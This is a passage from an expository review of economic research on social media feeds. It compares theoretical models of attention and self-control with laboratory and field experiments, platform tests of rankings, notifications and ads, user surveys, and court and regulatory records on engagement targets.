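With the settings used in most of the simulations, the first five posts cost a user 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. Suppose every post is worth 1 to her. If she gives costs their full weight, she stops after three posts and gains 1.75. If she counts only 40% of each cost, she watches four and gains 0.5. If she counts only 20%, she watches five and loses 2.5. The model has no reflective self that decides whether she logs in, so she can end up worse off than without the feed.

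The engagement feed puts the posts that interest the user most at the top. The consumer feed uses the same order, but when the next post would not be worth her time, it is designed to show her a dull one instead so that she leaves. This works best for users with moderately weak self-control. Those who give their time its proper weight stop soon enough anyway, and those with very little self-control read almost everything whatever the order. A third feed ranks posts by social quality, such as freedom from misinformation, whether or not they interest the user.

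Each of these feeds did best on the measure it was designed for. The engagement feed produced the most views, the consumer feed gave readers the largest gain, and the quality feed had the highest average quality. Lee and Sundaram propose another feed, in which users bid credits for places in their followers' feeds and those who post low-quality content pay a tax in credits. On a real network of 1,005 email users, it gave posters 36.3% more value than the other feeds did on average. This is not surprising, since it was the only feed in which posters could show how much they valued attention. The tax raised the quality of what people saw only modestly on the artificial networks, partly because a cap on credits returned some of the credits to low-quality posters.

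The simulations show that the groups' interests conflict under these assumptions, but not how large the conflict is on a real platform. The ranking programs are given an exact measure of how interesting each post is to every user. The consumer feed also requires information about when a post stops being worth the user's time, which Kleinberg and colleagues argue a platform can't learn from engagement alone.

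### The models compared

In the table below, a user's outside option is what she would have if the feed did not exist.

| Model | Source of the harm | What the platform controls | Can the user fall below her outside option? | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention (Hébert and Zhong) | Relevant content is rarer and more precise than she wants | Everything she learns | Not on average, if she understands the feed | Let her control the feed or pay for it |
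| Unlimited attention (Koh and Sanguanmoo; Saeedi and colleagues) | Answers come late | When she learns the answer | Not by her own estimate | Rival sources of similar information |
| Impulsive and reflective selves (Kleinberg and colleagues) | The platform mistakes engagement for enjoyment | Value, span and moreishness of content | Only if she starts without deciding to, or underestimates the feed's pull | Measure satisfaction directly; add breaks where content is very moreish |
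| Addictive services (Ichihashi and Kim) | Platforms give up quality to gain time | Addictiveness | No | Limits on use or a common cap on addictiveness; more competition only if users have time to spare |
| Advertising or subscription (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Naive users trust ads too much, which raises prices for everyone | Number of ads and subscription fee | Yes, even if she never joins | Tax advertising revenue |
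| Content creators (Chen and colleagues) | Some viewers see irrelevant content that motivates creators | Who sees which videos and ads | Not on average | Pay creators in money |
| Simulated feeds (Lee and Sundaram) | Users give too little weight to the cost of the next post | Order of posts | Yes | A feed that prompts her to stop |

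## Controlled experiments on attention and on social media use

The models so far give different reasons why people might spend a long time on a feed and get little from it, and experiments can help to tell these reasons apart. A user with weak self-control might feel better after quitting and might pay for a limit on her own use, but a rational user whom the platform keeps waiting should do neither. Hébert and Zhong also assume that people use their limited attention about as well as they can, an assumption economists have tested in the laboratory.

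### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students at New York University and Columbia a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. The students chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. In the simplest version, either 49 or 51 balls were red, with equal probability, and a student earned a reward for picking the option that matched. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but very few were. The students had to stay until everyone had finished, so guessing saved them effort more than time. In Hébert and Zhong's model, by contrast, the user gives up only time to get information.

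Tests like this require the researcher to know what people believed beforehand and what each option was worth, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but hard on a real feed.

Dean and Neligh first tested whether people are more attentive when they have more to gain. They gave 28 students a choice between a sure 50 points and a second option that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Each point was a 1% chance of winning $20. The students had little to gain from counting the balls, and when there were 51 red balls they chose the second option only 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made counting worthwhile. Students who counted 51 red balls also learned that the second option was the best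 one, and its share rose to 56%. If the students had been equally attentive in both cases, the new option could not have made them choose the second one more often.

In another experiment, with 52 students, the reward for a right answer ranged from a 5% to a 95% chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The choices of 81% of the students did not depart significantly from the general theory of rational inattention, which here requires only that people use what they learn sensibly and never become less accurate when more is at stake. Dean and Neligh admit that this is an undemanding test.

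The same data count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention for each question, because the students learned more when they could earn more. Hébert and Zhong's capacity limit is consistent with this finding, because the user in their model can always learn more by staying longer.

Shannon's measure did much worse. If effort is proportional to the fall in entropy, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer should rise in proportion to the reward. At the lowest reward, the students were right about twice as often as they were wrong. With a reward 19 times as large, they should have made fewer than one mistake in 100,000 questions, but they got one in four wrong. Averaging over people with different abilities can produce part of this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly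 more slowly than Shannon's measure implies, and in eight it rose significantly faster.

Shannon's measure also implies that some mistakes should be equally common when they are not. Dean and Neligh asked 23 students to judge whether more than 50 balls were red, with the true number varying more widely. By Shannon's measure, the students should have done as well with 51 red balls as with 60, since the right answer and the reward are the same. Instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50.

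One prediction that matters for the film-goer did better. On a feed of her own, she would stop at 73.1% certainty whether she started at 50% or 60%. Dean and Neligh tested this by telling 54 students that one number of red balls was more likely than the other, with probabilities of up to 85%. Among students who were predicted to keep looking, final beliefs were mostly the same as when the odds were even. Only one of six comparisons showed a difference, and it was weak. Students whose usual level of certainty was below the new starting belief were predicted to stop looking and pick the more likely number every time, but only about 30% did.

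### What the film-goer's numbers depend on

These results don't undermine Hébert and Zhong's main theorem, because its proof holds for a family of information measures that includes more than Shannon's. Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that the best fit is a generalisation of Shannon's measure that allows a more flexible response to rewards and makes some possibilities harder to tell apart than others. One of the formulas they fitted, *generalised entropy*, belongs to Hébert and Zhong's family. It has an extra parameter that sets how steeply effort rises as a person approaches certainty. This parameter equals 1 for Shannon's measure and is about 13 when fitted to the students' response to rewards.

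The figures in the film example change a good deal under this formula if the film-goer's effort follows the curve fitted to the 52 students, scaled so that she would still stop at 73.1% on her own feed.

| | Shannon's measure | Curve fitted to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty on her own feed | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Certainty on the platform's feed | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| Length of the platform's visit, compared with her own choice | 3.8 times | 12 times |
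| Welfare gap | 0.240 | 0.415 |
| User's gain on the platform's feed | 0 | 0 |

The platform still takes everything, but most of the extra waiting now gives her almost no benefit, because the last few percentage points of certainty are so hard to gain. To avoid a joint loss, the platform would have to earn about 80% of what the extra time costs her, instead of 38%. The "narrow and deep" feed also becomes harder to recognise, since a user who ends up 78% sure looks much like one who ends up 73% sure. A fit to one task with coloured balls is a poor guide to how people watch videos, so the right-hand column is no more reliable as a forecast than the left, but it does show that researchers cannot use the size of the distortion in the film example to test the theory.

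Dean and Neligh also tested a second formula, in which effort rises more than proportionally with the total information received, as it would if people tired. It fitted the response to rewards about equally well and best described 43% of the students in the experiment with unequal starting beliefs. This formula is harder to reconcile with Hébert and Zhong's model, which assumes that a user can process as much in the fortieth minute as in the first. If she tires, a platform that relies on one highly informative item at the end of a long wait delivers it when she is least able to absorb it.

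The experiments test only the user's half of the model. The students could see the whole screen from the start, and nobody earned anything by keeping them looking. Dean and Neligh's results therefore do not show whether people would sit through a long uninformative stretch to reach one decisive item, as dilution requires. A laboratory could study this by pairing participants, with one choosing what the other sees and earning money for every minute the other stays.

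### Paying people to leave

Field experiments can show what happens when a user stops using a feed, though they do not observe what she learns. If the feed leaves her no better off than she would be without it, she should give it up for a token payment and feel no different afterwards.

The largest experiment on quitting social media took place before the US election of November 2020. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks without the platform. Meta's researchers took part, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the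 final say over the analysis and the text.

After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who had left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the others (p < 0.001). For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.016), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07. The wider study examined 61 outcomes, enough that some will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only the Facebook result passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

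These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to a little above the 52nd. The average psychological intervention has about four and a half times as large an effect, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues use for comparison. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow randomly assigned 2,897 people and found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks without Facebook.

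Hébert and Zhong's theory roughly predicts an effect this close to zero, but it does not predict that users who were already free to leave would feel better after leaving. A rational user could still feel better if she gave up something useful but unpleasant, such as news about a tense election. Allcott and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, as the effect was not significantly larger for people who were more involved in politics.

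Phone records from about a quarter of the participants show that people who left Facebook freed 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. Those who left Instagram freed 20 minutes and spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. If these were as bad for people as Instagram, an experiment like this would find no effect.

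The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people whom Meta invited completed the study, and all of those who did had agreed in advance to leave the platform for $25 a week, so the sample left out users who valued it at more than that. The average effect for all users might well be lower than 0.060, or even negative.

In subgroups that the researchers had not specified beforehand, the Instagram effect was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002), while the Facebook effect was larger for people over 35. People who had used the platforms more than the median did not gain significantly more from leaving, although they should have if every minute on a feed did the same harm.

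### Paying for limits on oneself

Self-control problems are easier to detect when people can choose to restrict their own use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could use the app to set daily limits for each of these, which took effect the next day. In most cases they could not override a limit after reaching it.

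Setting limits was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limit-setting tool.

That payment is harder to reconcile with Hébert and Zhong's model than the limits themselves. A limit would leave the film-goer no worse off on the platform's feed, so she might set one if a researcher suggested it, but she would never pay for it. Allcott and colleagues' surveys did walk people through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. But that guidance doesn't easily explain why people kept the limits for three months.

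A second random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app less now makes people want it less later.

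The bonus also tests the "no gain" prediction, although the researchers did not intend it to. A user who only just breaks even on her visits would give them all up for even a tiny payment. Participants offered $2.50 an hour gave up about two-fifths of their time on the apps, so they must have valued most of the remaining time at more than that. Part of the reason is that browsers and YouTube have many uses besides showing a feed. Even so, the pattern looks more like ordinary demand, in which some hours are valuable and others are barely worth having, than like the result of a platform taking the whole gain.

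To estimate how much use is due to weak self-control, Allcott and colleagues combined the results of both treatments in a model. They calculate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because in the model each day's excess use strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions such as a straight-line demand curve. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population makes the estimate larger.

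The participants were largely aware of the problem. They underestimated their future use by only six minutes a day, or 4%. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users who foresee their lapses are not made worse off by a feed they choose to open, so most of these participants were probably no worse off with the apps than without them.

In *Digital addiction*, a Brookings Institution policy paper published five years later, the same researchers (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimate that overuse costs the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, this is less than 30 cents per excess hour. A third of people's use can therefore be unwanted at little cost to them, because most of those minutes are nearly worth having. The paper compares the total cost in the United States, about $20 billion a year, with estimates that a single platform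 gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value.

Participants vary widely around the average. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut back by more than a fifth. A theory that assumes rational users may describe those who did not want to change quite well, but describe those who wanted to cut back badly.

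### A price for everyone leaving

The $50 billion and $300 billion estimates of value also have a weakness, because they measure what a person loses by leaving the platform while everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person can lose by leaving alone even when users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

According to the researchers' later account, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they first asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money each would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told students that they would later draw an amount at random and make a real offer only to those whose answers implied they would accept it, so students would do best by stating their true price. The researchers then repeated the question, but told students that they would also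 ask the other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or would need to receive, to have all participants at their university deactivate together.

| Average value to current users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else keeps using it | $55 | $47 |
| Some others also leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with all participants on campus leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

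About 90% of users gained from the platforms by the first measure, but by the last, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone had left. Students who didn't use the platforms favoured removal even more, with 83% of those not on TikTok willing to pay something to remove it from their campus.

The average TikTok user was $55 better off using it than being the only one without it, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Being the only one without TikTok was therefore $79 worse than nobody having it, which is a rough measure of the cost of being left out. For Instagram the figure is $53. When the researchers asked people why they kept using a platform they wanted deactivated, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% gave as their main reason for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

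Answers to hypothetical questions differed from the experimental results. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, while 46% valued it negatively. The experiment concerned a campus for four weeks, whereas the hypothetical questions concerned the whole world permanently, so the answers need not match. Still, the differences suggest caution about the exact shares. College students are also not typical users. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% wanted a world without it.

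These results count against Hébert and Zhong's prediction in two ways. Most users are substantially better off on the platform than they would be if they alone left, which is the only alternative a user can choose. Many of them would still be better off if the platform didn't exist, which can't happen in a model where the user's alternative is fixed.

But the two ideas can be combined. A platform can hold people for longer by making it unpleasant to stay away. Suppose everyone is talking about the feed, and missing it would leave the film-goer 0.1 worse off, which is equal to losing five minutes of her time. The platform could keep her for 50 minutes on average instead of 42, and she would end up 0.1 worse off than if the feed had never existed. She would still be perfectly rational, and a time limit would still be worth nothing to her.

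### Changing the order of the feed

People who quit a platform lose contact with friends, messages and habits as well as the ranked feed, so to isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to leave people on the platform and change what they see first. The simplest change is to show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Guess and others (2023) replaced the usual feed with this one in a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in that study became less engaged with the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

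Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, at least 85% of whom reported using their assigned feed most of the time.

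For people who had been on X's chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For people who had been on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance (−0.12 to 0.01). Neither switch had a significant effect on life satisfaction.

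Life satisfaction depends on health, money and family, so even a much more useful feed would hardly change it. More engagement with no more satisfaction is therefore only weak evidence that a feed keeps people without rewarding them, though it is what we would expect from such a feed. The chronological feed is also a poor proxy for what users want, because it doesn't rank items by how well they answer a user's question. A user may leave it early because she has found what she came for or because she has given up.

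The political results give some reason to doubt another of Hébert and Zhong's assumptions, that users know how the feed selects items and allow for this. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), and switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and people kept following the activists they had found through it. The shift doesn't prove that real users fail to allow for the selection, since people who learn the same facts would also move in the same direction.

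The longest experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five new rankings at once with a sample of 9,386 people. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, a second also moved down insults and outrage, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties or appealed to supporters of both.

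Taken together, the new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. People reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce hostility without necessarily losing engagement. The increase in active time on X supports this conclusion, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people saw on their phones.

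Time spent and well-being are easier to compare when the experiments stand side by side.

| What changed | Change in use, minutes a day | Change in well-being, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No Facebook for five more weeks | −37 | +0.060 |
| No Instagram for five more weeks | −20 | +0.041 |
| $2.50 for each hour of reduced use | −56 | +0.09 |
| Limits that people set for themselves | −22 | +0.04 (not significant) |
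| Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | −0.37, −0.20 and +0.32 | No detectable effect |

In each of the first four rows, well-being improved by about 0.002 standard deviations for every minute a day that people gave up. The researchers measured well-being in different ways and the estimates are imprecise, so the agreement may be partly luck. But at roughly that rate, the new rankings' effect on time spent would have changed well-being by less than 0.001 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The lack of an effect in the last row is therefore very weak evidence that rankings don't matter to users. The experiment might have detected an effect if the rankings had made each minute much better or worse, but people spend only part of their day on these sites, and a smaller part on them at a desktop computer.

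### The feed a user would choose for herself

These experiments compare the platform's feed with no feed, with less of the same feed, or with a feed that somebody else designed. None of them measures the user-optimal benchmark. The welfare gap could be large even if leaving the platform made no difference to anyone.

Some researchers have begun to build feeds around what users say they want. In one experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants saw two feeds side by side, both drawn from posts that Twitter had recommended to them. One used Twitter's engagement ranking and the other ranked posts by values. This design holds the supply of content constant, unlike a comparison with a chronological feed. But each feed was a fixed list of 20 posts, so the experiment leaves out the waiting that Hébert and Zhong's argument depends on. In *Understanding the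 Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people according to those people's stated values. The study concludes that ranking by stated preferences could improve feeds and user satisfaction. However, participants did not have to spend the time on these feeds that a reader would.

To measure the benchmark, researchers would have to let people choose how often relevant items appear in their feed and how much detail the items contain, then have them use that feed for several weeks. They could then make random offers, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, to find out how much people would pay to keep the new feed instead of returning to the platform's. The average amount would be an estimate of the welfare gap. If Hébert and Zhong are right, people would pay for the new feed and make shorter visits to it. If the problem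 is mainly self-control, they would pay more for a feed that came to an end.

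## Platforms' own tests, audits of feeds and user surveys

Outside researchers can see what a feed shows, but not what the platform could have shown instead. Platforms have records of both, and they test changes on millions of people at a time. Some of their results have become public through research papers, leaks and lawsuits. These results help show whether real platforms spread useful items thinly and hold back whatever would let the user leave, as Hébert and Zhong's model predicts.

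### Worse search results that raised revenue

A person who uses a search engine has a question and leaves once she has the answer, much like the user in the model. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor results. Among these users, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because they had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked more relevant beside the poor results.

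Microsoft's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by their goals the bug was a success. Kohavi and colleagues argued that the gains would not last, because people would gradually move to competitors. They split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

An experiment can't measure the effect on the number of users, because the experimenters fix the size of each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as their key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. If poor results raise queries per session by 10%, a fall of just over 9% in sessions per user cancels the increase in total queries.

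The case is more than a decade old and the bug was accidental, but it confirms that a platform can earn more, at least for a while, when its users take longer to finish a task. However, Bing's users got nothing for the extra effort, whereas the film-goer gets a more reliable answer by waiting longer.

### Google's dispute over counting queries

Google's search executives argued about the same problem in February 2019. Revenue was weak, and the company planned to target 2% more commercial queries that year. In emails that later became evidence in the US government's antitrust case, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2023) discuss whether to accept the target. Shashi Thakur warned that helping people finish their tasks efficiently could reduce queries in the short term, though it would increase them eventually. Thakur compared search to a shopping mall that wants people to return often, even if they look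 at fewer products on each visit. The team could not fine-tune the number of queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys".

Ben Gomes, then the head of Search, wrote in a draft email that Google could easily increase queries in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction. Gomes never sent the draft and testified that Google would never do such things, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The US Department of Justice (2023) also released an email in which a colleague worried about sales asked for "very scrappy tactical tweaks" that would increase queries. One suggestion was to leave more space around the search box. The email is evidence that the search team was under pressure, but not that the team made results worse. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads*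 reports that Google later replaced the count of single queries with a measure of groups of queries.

The risk that users will leave protects them only if they have an alternative. In ruling that Google had a monopoly in search, a US court noted an internal study which found that Google could degrade its results without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, though this doesn't mean that Google did so. Ryan Moulton, a Google ranking engineer, publicly disputed the courts' account of search quality and said that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, as Search Engine Roundtable reports. Both claims can be true, because revenue can hold steady if people attempt fewer tasks but need more searches for each one.

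### Fewer notifications and more ads

Companies have published several tests of how often to show notifications and ads, which are easier to count than useful posts. For a year, Facebook sent one group of users only the few notifications it expected them to find most relevant. These users visited less at first, but by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who received the usual number. The blogger exde601e (2023) quotes this account from Meta's analysts at length in *Analytics at Meta*.

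Instagram has had similar results. Meta (2022) reported cutting notifications substantially with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes another large cut, after which people clicked on a higher share of the remaining notifications. The click rate is weak evidence of satisfaction, because it rises whenever a company drops the notifications that people click least.

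The film-goer also gets rarer and better items on the platform's optimal feed, but she has to wait longer for them. Facebook left out notifications that people cared less about, and leaving them out need not delay the ones they wanted. Facebook's result fits the prediction that a platform paid for all attention gains nothing from filler.

Instagram deliberately delays some notifications. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* explains that most go out immediately, but that the system picks the best time for less urgent ones, "ensuring optimal user engagement and response". A platform designed for users' welfare would also hold some notifications to avoid waking people at night, so the delay alone does not show its purpose.

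Pandora, an internet radio service, ran the largest published test of ads between June 2014 and April 2016. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, compared almost 35 million listeners who heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. Group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%.

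Only 18% of this decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't use it at all that month. Hébert and Zhong's model leaves out whether and how often people return, which accounted for most of the decline.

The response was also small. Listeners in the control group heard 3.6 ads an hour, so one more ad an hour was a 28% increase. Even with less listening, Pandora would have played about 25% more ads in total. The number still listening in the final month fell by only 0.9%. If every listener had been indifferent between using Pandora and doing without it, the extra ad would have driven all of them away. Most listeners were therefore better off with Pandora than without it, contrary to the prediction that users gain nothing.

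The model fits music poorly because listeners enjoy each minute and aren't waiting for an answer. But Facebook users also react weakly to ads. In an outside experiment by Stalinski (2026), hiding 82% of Facebook's ads raised time on the platform by only 6%.

Google ran long tests of search ads, and *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and colleagues, 2015) reports that people who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on later ones. Such tests led Google to halve the number of ads it showed on mobile searches. A Google witness cited this research at the antitrust trial to explain why the company didn't show more ads. According to The Capitol Forum (2023), the witness said more ads would raise revenue "in the very short term" but make users go away. But in a 2019 email, Nick Fox remarked that the ads team's approach had produced two and a half screens of ads on mobile searches, along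 with strong revenue growth.

### When short and long tests disagree

Pandora's listeners took 12 to 15 months to respond fully to the change in ads, so a month-long test would have measured only a third of the effect. In other tests, even the direction of the effect changed over time.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes two such reversals. Facebook's ranking formula includes terms for the quality of posts, some of which push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads. The company removed many of these terms for a random group of users. YouTube did roughly the opposite and moved "trashy" videos down its rankings.

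| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook uses fewer quality terms | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube moves "trashy" videos down | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sends few notifications | Use falls | Use higher after a year |
| Pandora plays one more ad an hour | Listening down about 0.7% after a month | Listening down 2.1% after 21 months |

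Companies have more reason to publish a test if it found that treating users well was profitable. This selective publication is less of a concern for the Facebook test of quality terms, because that test became public through leaked documents.

In Hébert and Zhong's model, short and long tests would give the same result, because the user knows from the start how often relevant items arrive and how precise they are, and responds to any change at once. Suppose the film-goer is used to the platform's optimal feed, with its average wait of 42 minutes, and the platform raises the items' precision from 92.4% to 95% without telling her. If she knew, she would refuse to watch, because she would lose more by waiting than she would gain from a better choice. Until she finds out, her visits last 49 minutes on average, 17% longer than before. The platform would judge the change a success after a two-week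 test, but might find after a year-long test that she had left.

While she is learning, she loses 0.09 per visit compared with guessing. Slow learning can therefore leave even a user with perfect self-control worse off than without the feed. It also changes the platform's incentives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing, although they may judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months. A platform that relied only on the short tests would push its feed past the point that is most profitable in the long run.

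The delays at Pandora do not prove that users learn slowly, because users may notice a change immediately but take time to change their habits. If slow learning is part of the reason, though, the model will work best for a feed that has stayed the same for a year or more, and few feeds do. Collis points out in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests every day. Users may therefore never quite catch up.

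### What users say they want to see

If a feed holds people's attention without giving them much, they should rate its content poorly relative to the time they spend on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The researchers collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered yes, indifferent or no when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

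Users rated Twitter's selections only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets (p = 0.022). Among political tweets, they rated Twitter's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower (p = 0.005). Reading Twitter's selections made them 0.27 standard deviations angrier, but also 0.12 standard deviations happier.

Ranking has a much larger effect on how much people read. In a test that Twitter began in 2016, users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. People therefore read far more under a ranking they barely prefer. Hébert and Zhong's theory could explain this, but so could weak self-control. Engagement ranking also makes people more likely to keep returning over months or years, which suggests that many get something from it that a chronological feed lacks.

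An average rating is also a crude test of the model, which predicts fewer but more informative relevant items. On a three-point scale, a mildly pleasant tweet gets the same "yes" as one that makes the whole visit worthwhile. Milli and colleagues left out ads, so their results don't cover paid filler either. Their participants were younger than Twitter users in general, with 53% under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey.

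Platforms run similar surveys of their own users. Facebook and Instagram have asked "Is this post worth your time?", and YouTube has asked "What did you think of this video?" They ask a small random sample of users, which avoids relying on the few people who press feedback buttons. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

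Low scores on such questions do not by themselves show that a feed wastes time. On the feed that the film-goer would choose for herself, about one video in 22 is relevant, so she would say that 95% of the videos were not worth her time. On the platform's feed, where one in 85 is relevant, that share would be about 99%. She waits much longer for a relevant video on the platform's feed, but the share of videos she rejects is only slightly higher.

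Questions about single posts also miss regret over a whole visit. In their phone-use experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked people how much they wanted to cut back. But someone may want to spend less time either because she can't stop or because the feed takes too long to show her what she wants. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking people, just after a visit, whether they would rather have stopped earlier or found the same things sooner.

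### Targets in court and regulatory records

Court records are better evidence of what a company aimed for than of what its feed did to users. At the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% in 2016. Zuckerberg replied that the company no longer has such goals, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). A 2022 document included "milestones" that projected longer daily use of Instagram. KQ2 reports that Zuckerberg denied these were goals, saying "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see", and described time spent as a way to measure success against competitors such as TikTok.

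The email shows that Meta once had a target for time spent. The plaintiff alleges that Meta and YouTube designed their products to addict children, which both companies dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's lawyer pointed to disagreement among scientists about whether social media addiction exists, and YouTube's lawyer said that the plaintiff had watched an average of 29 minutes a day over five years. Neither the target nor the average shows whether the feed withheld anything from users, because a platform can also increase time spent by showing people better videos.

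The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the Commission concluded that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission objected to autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

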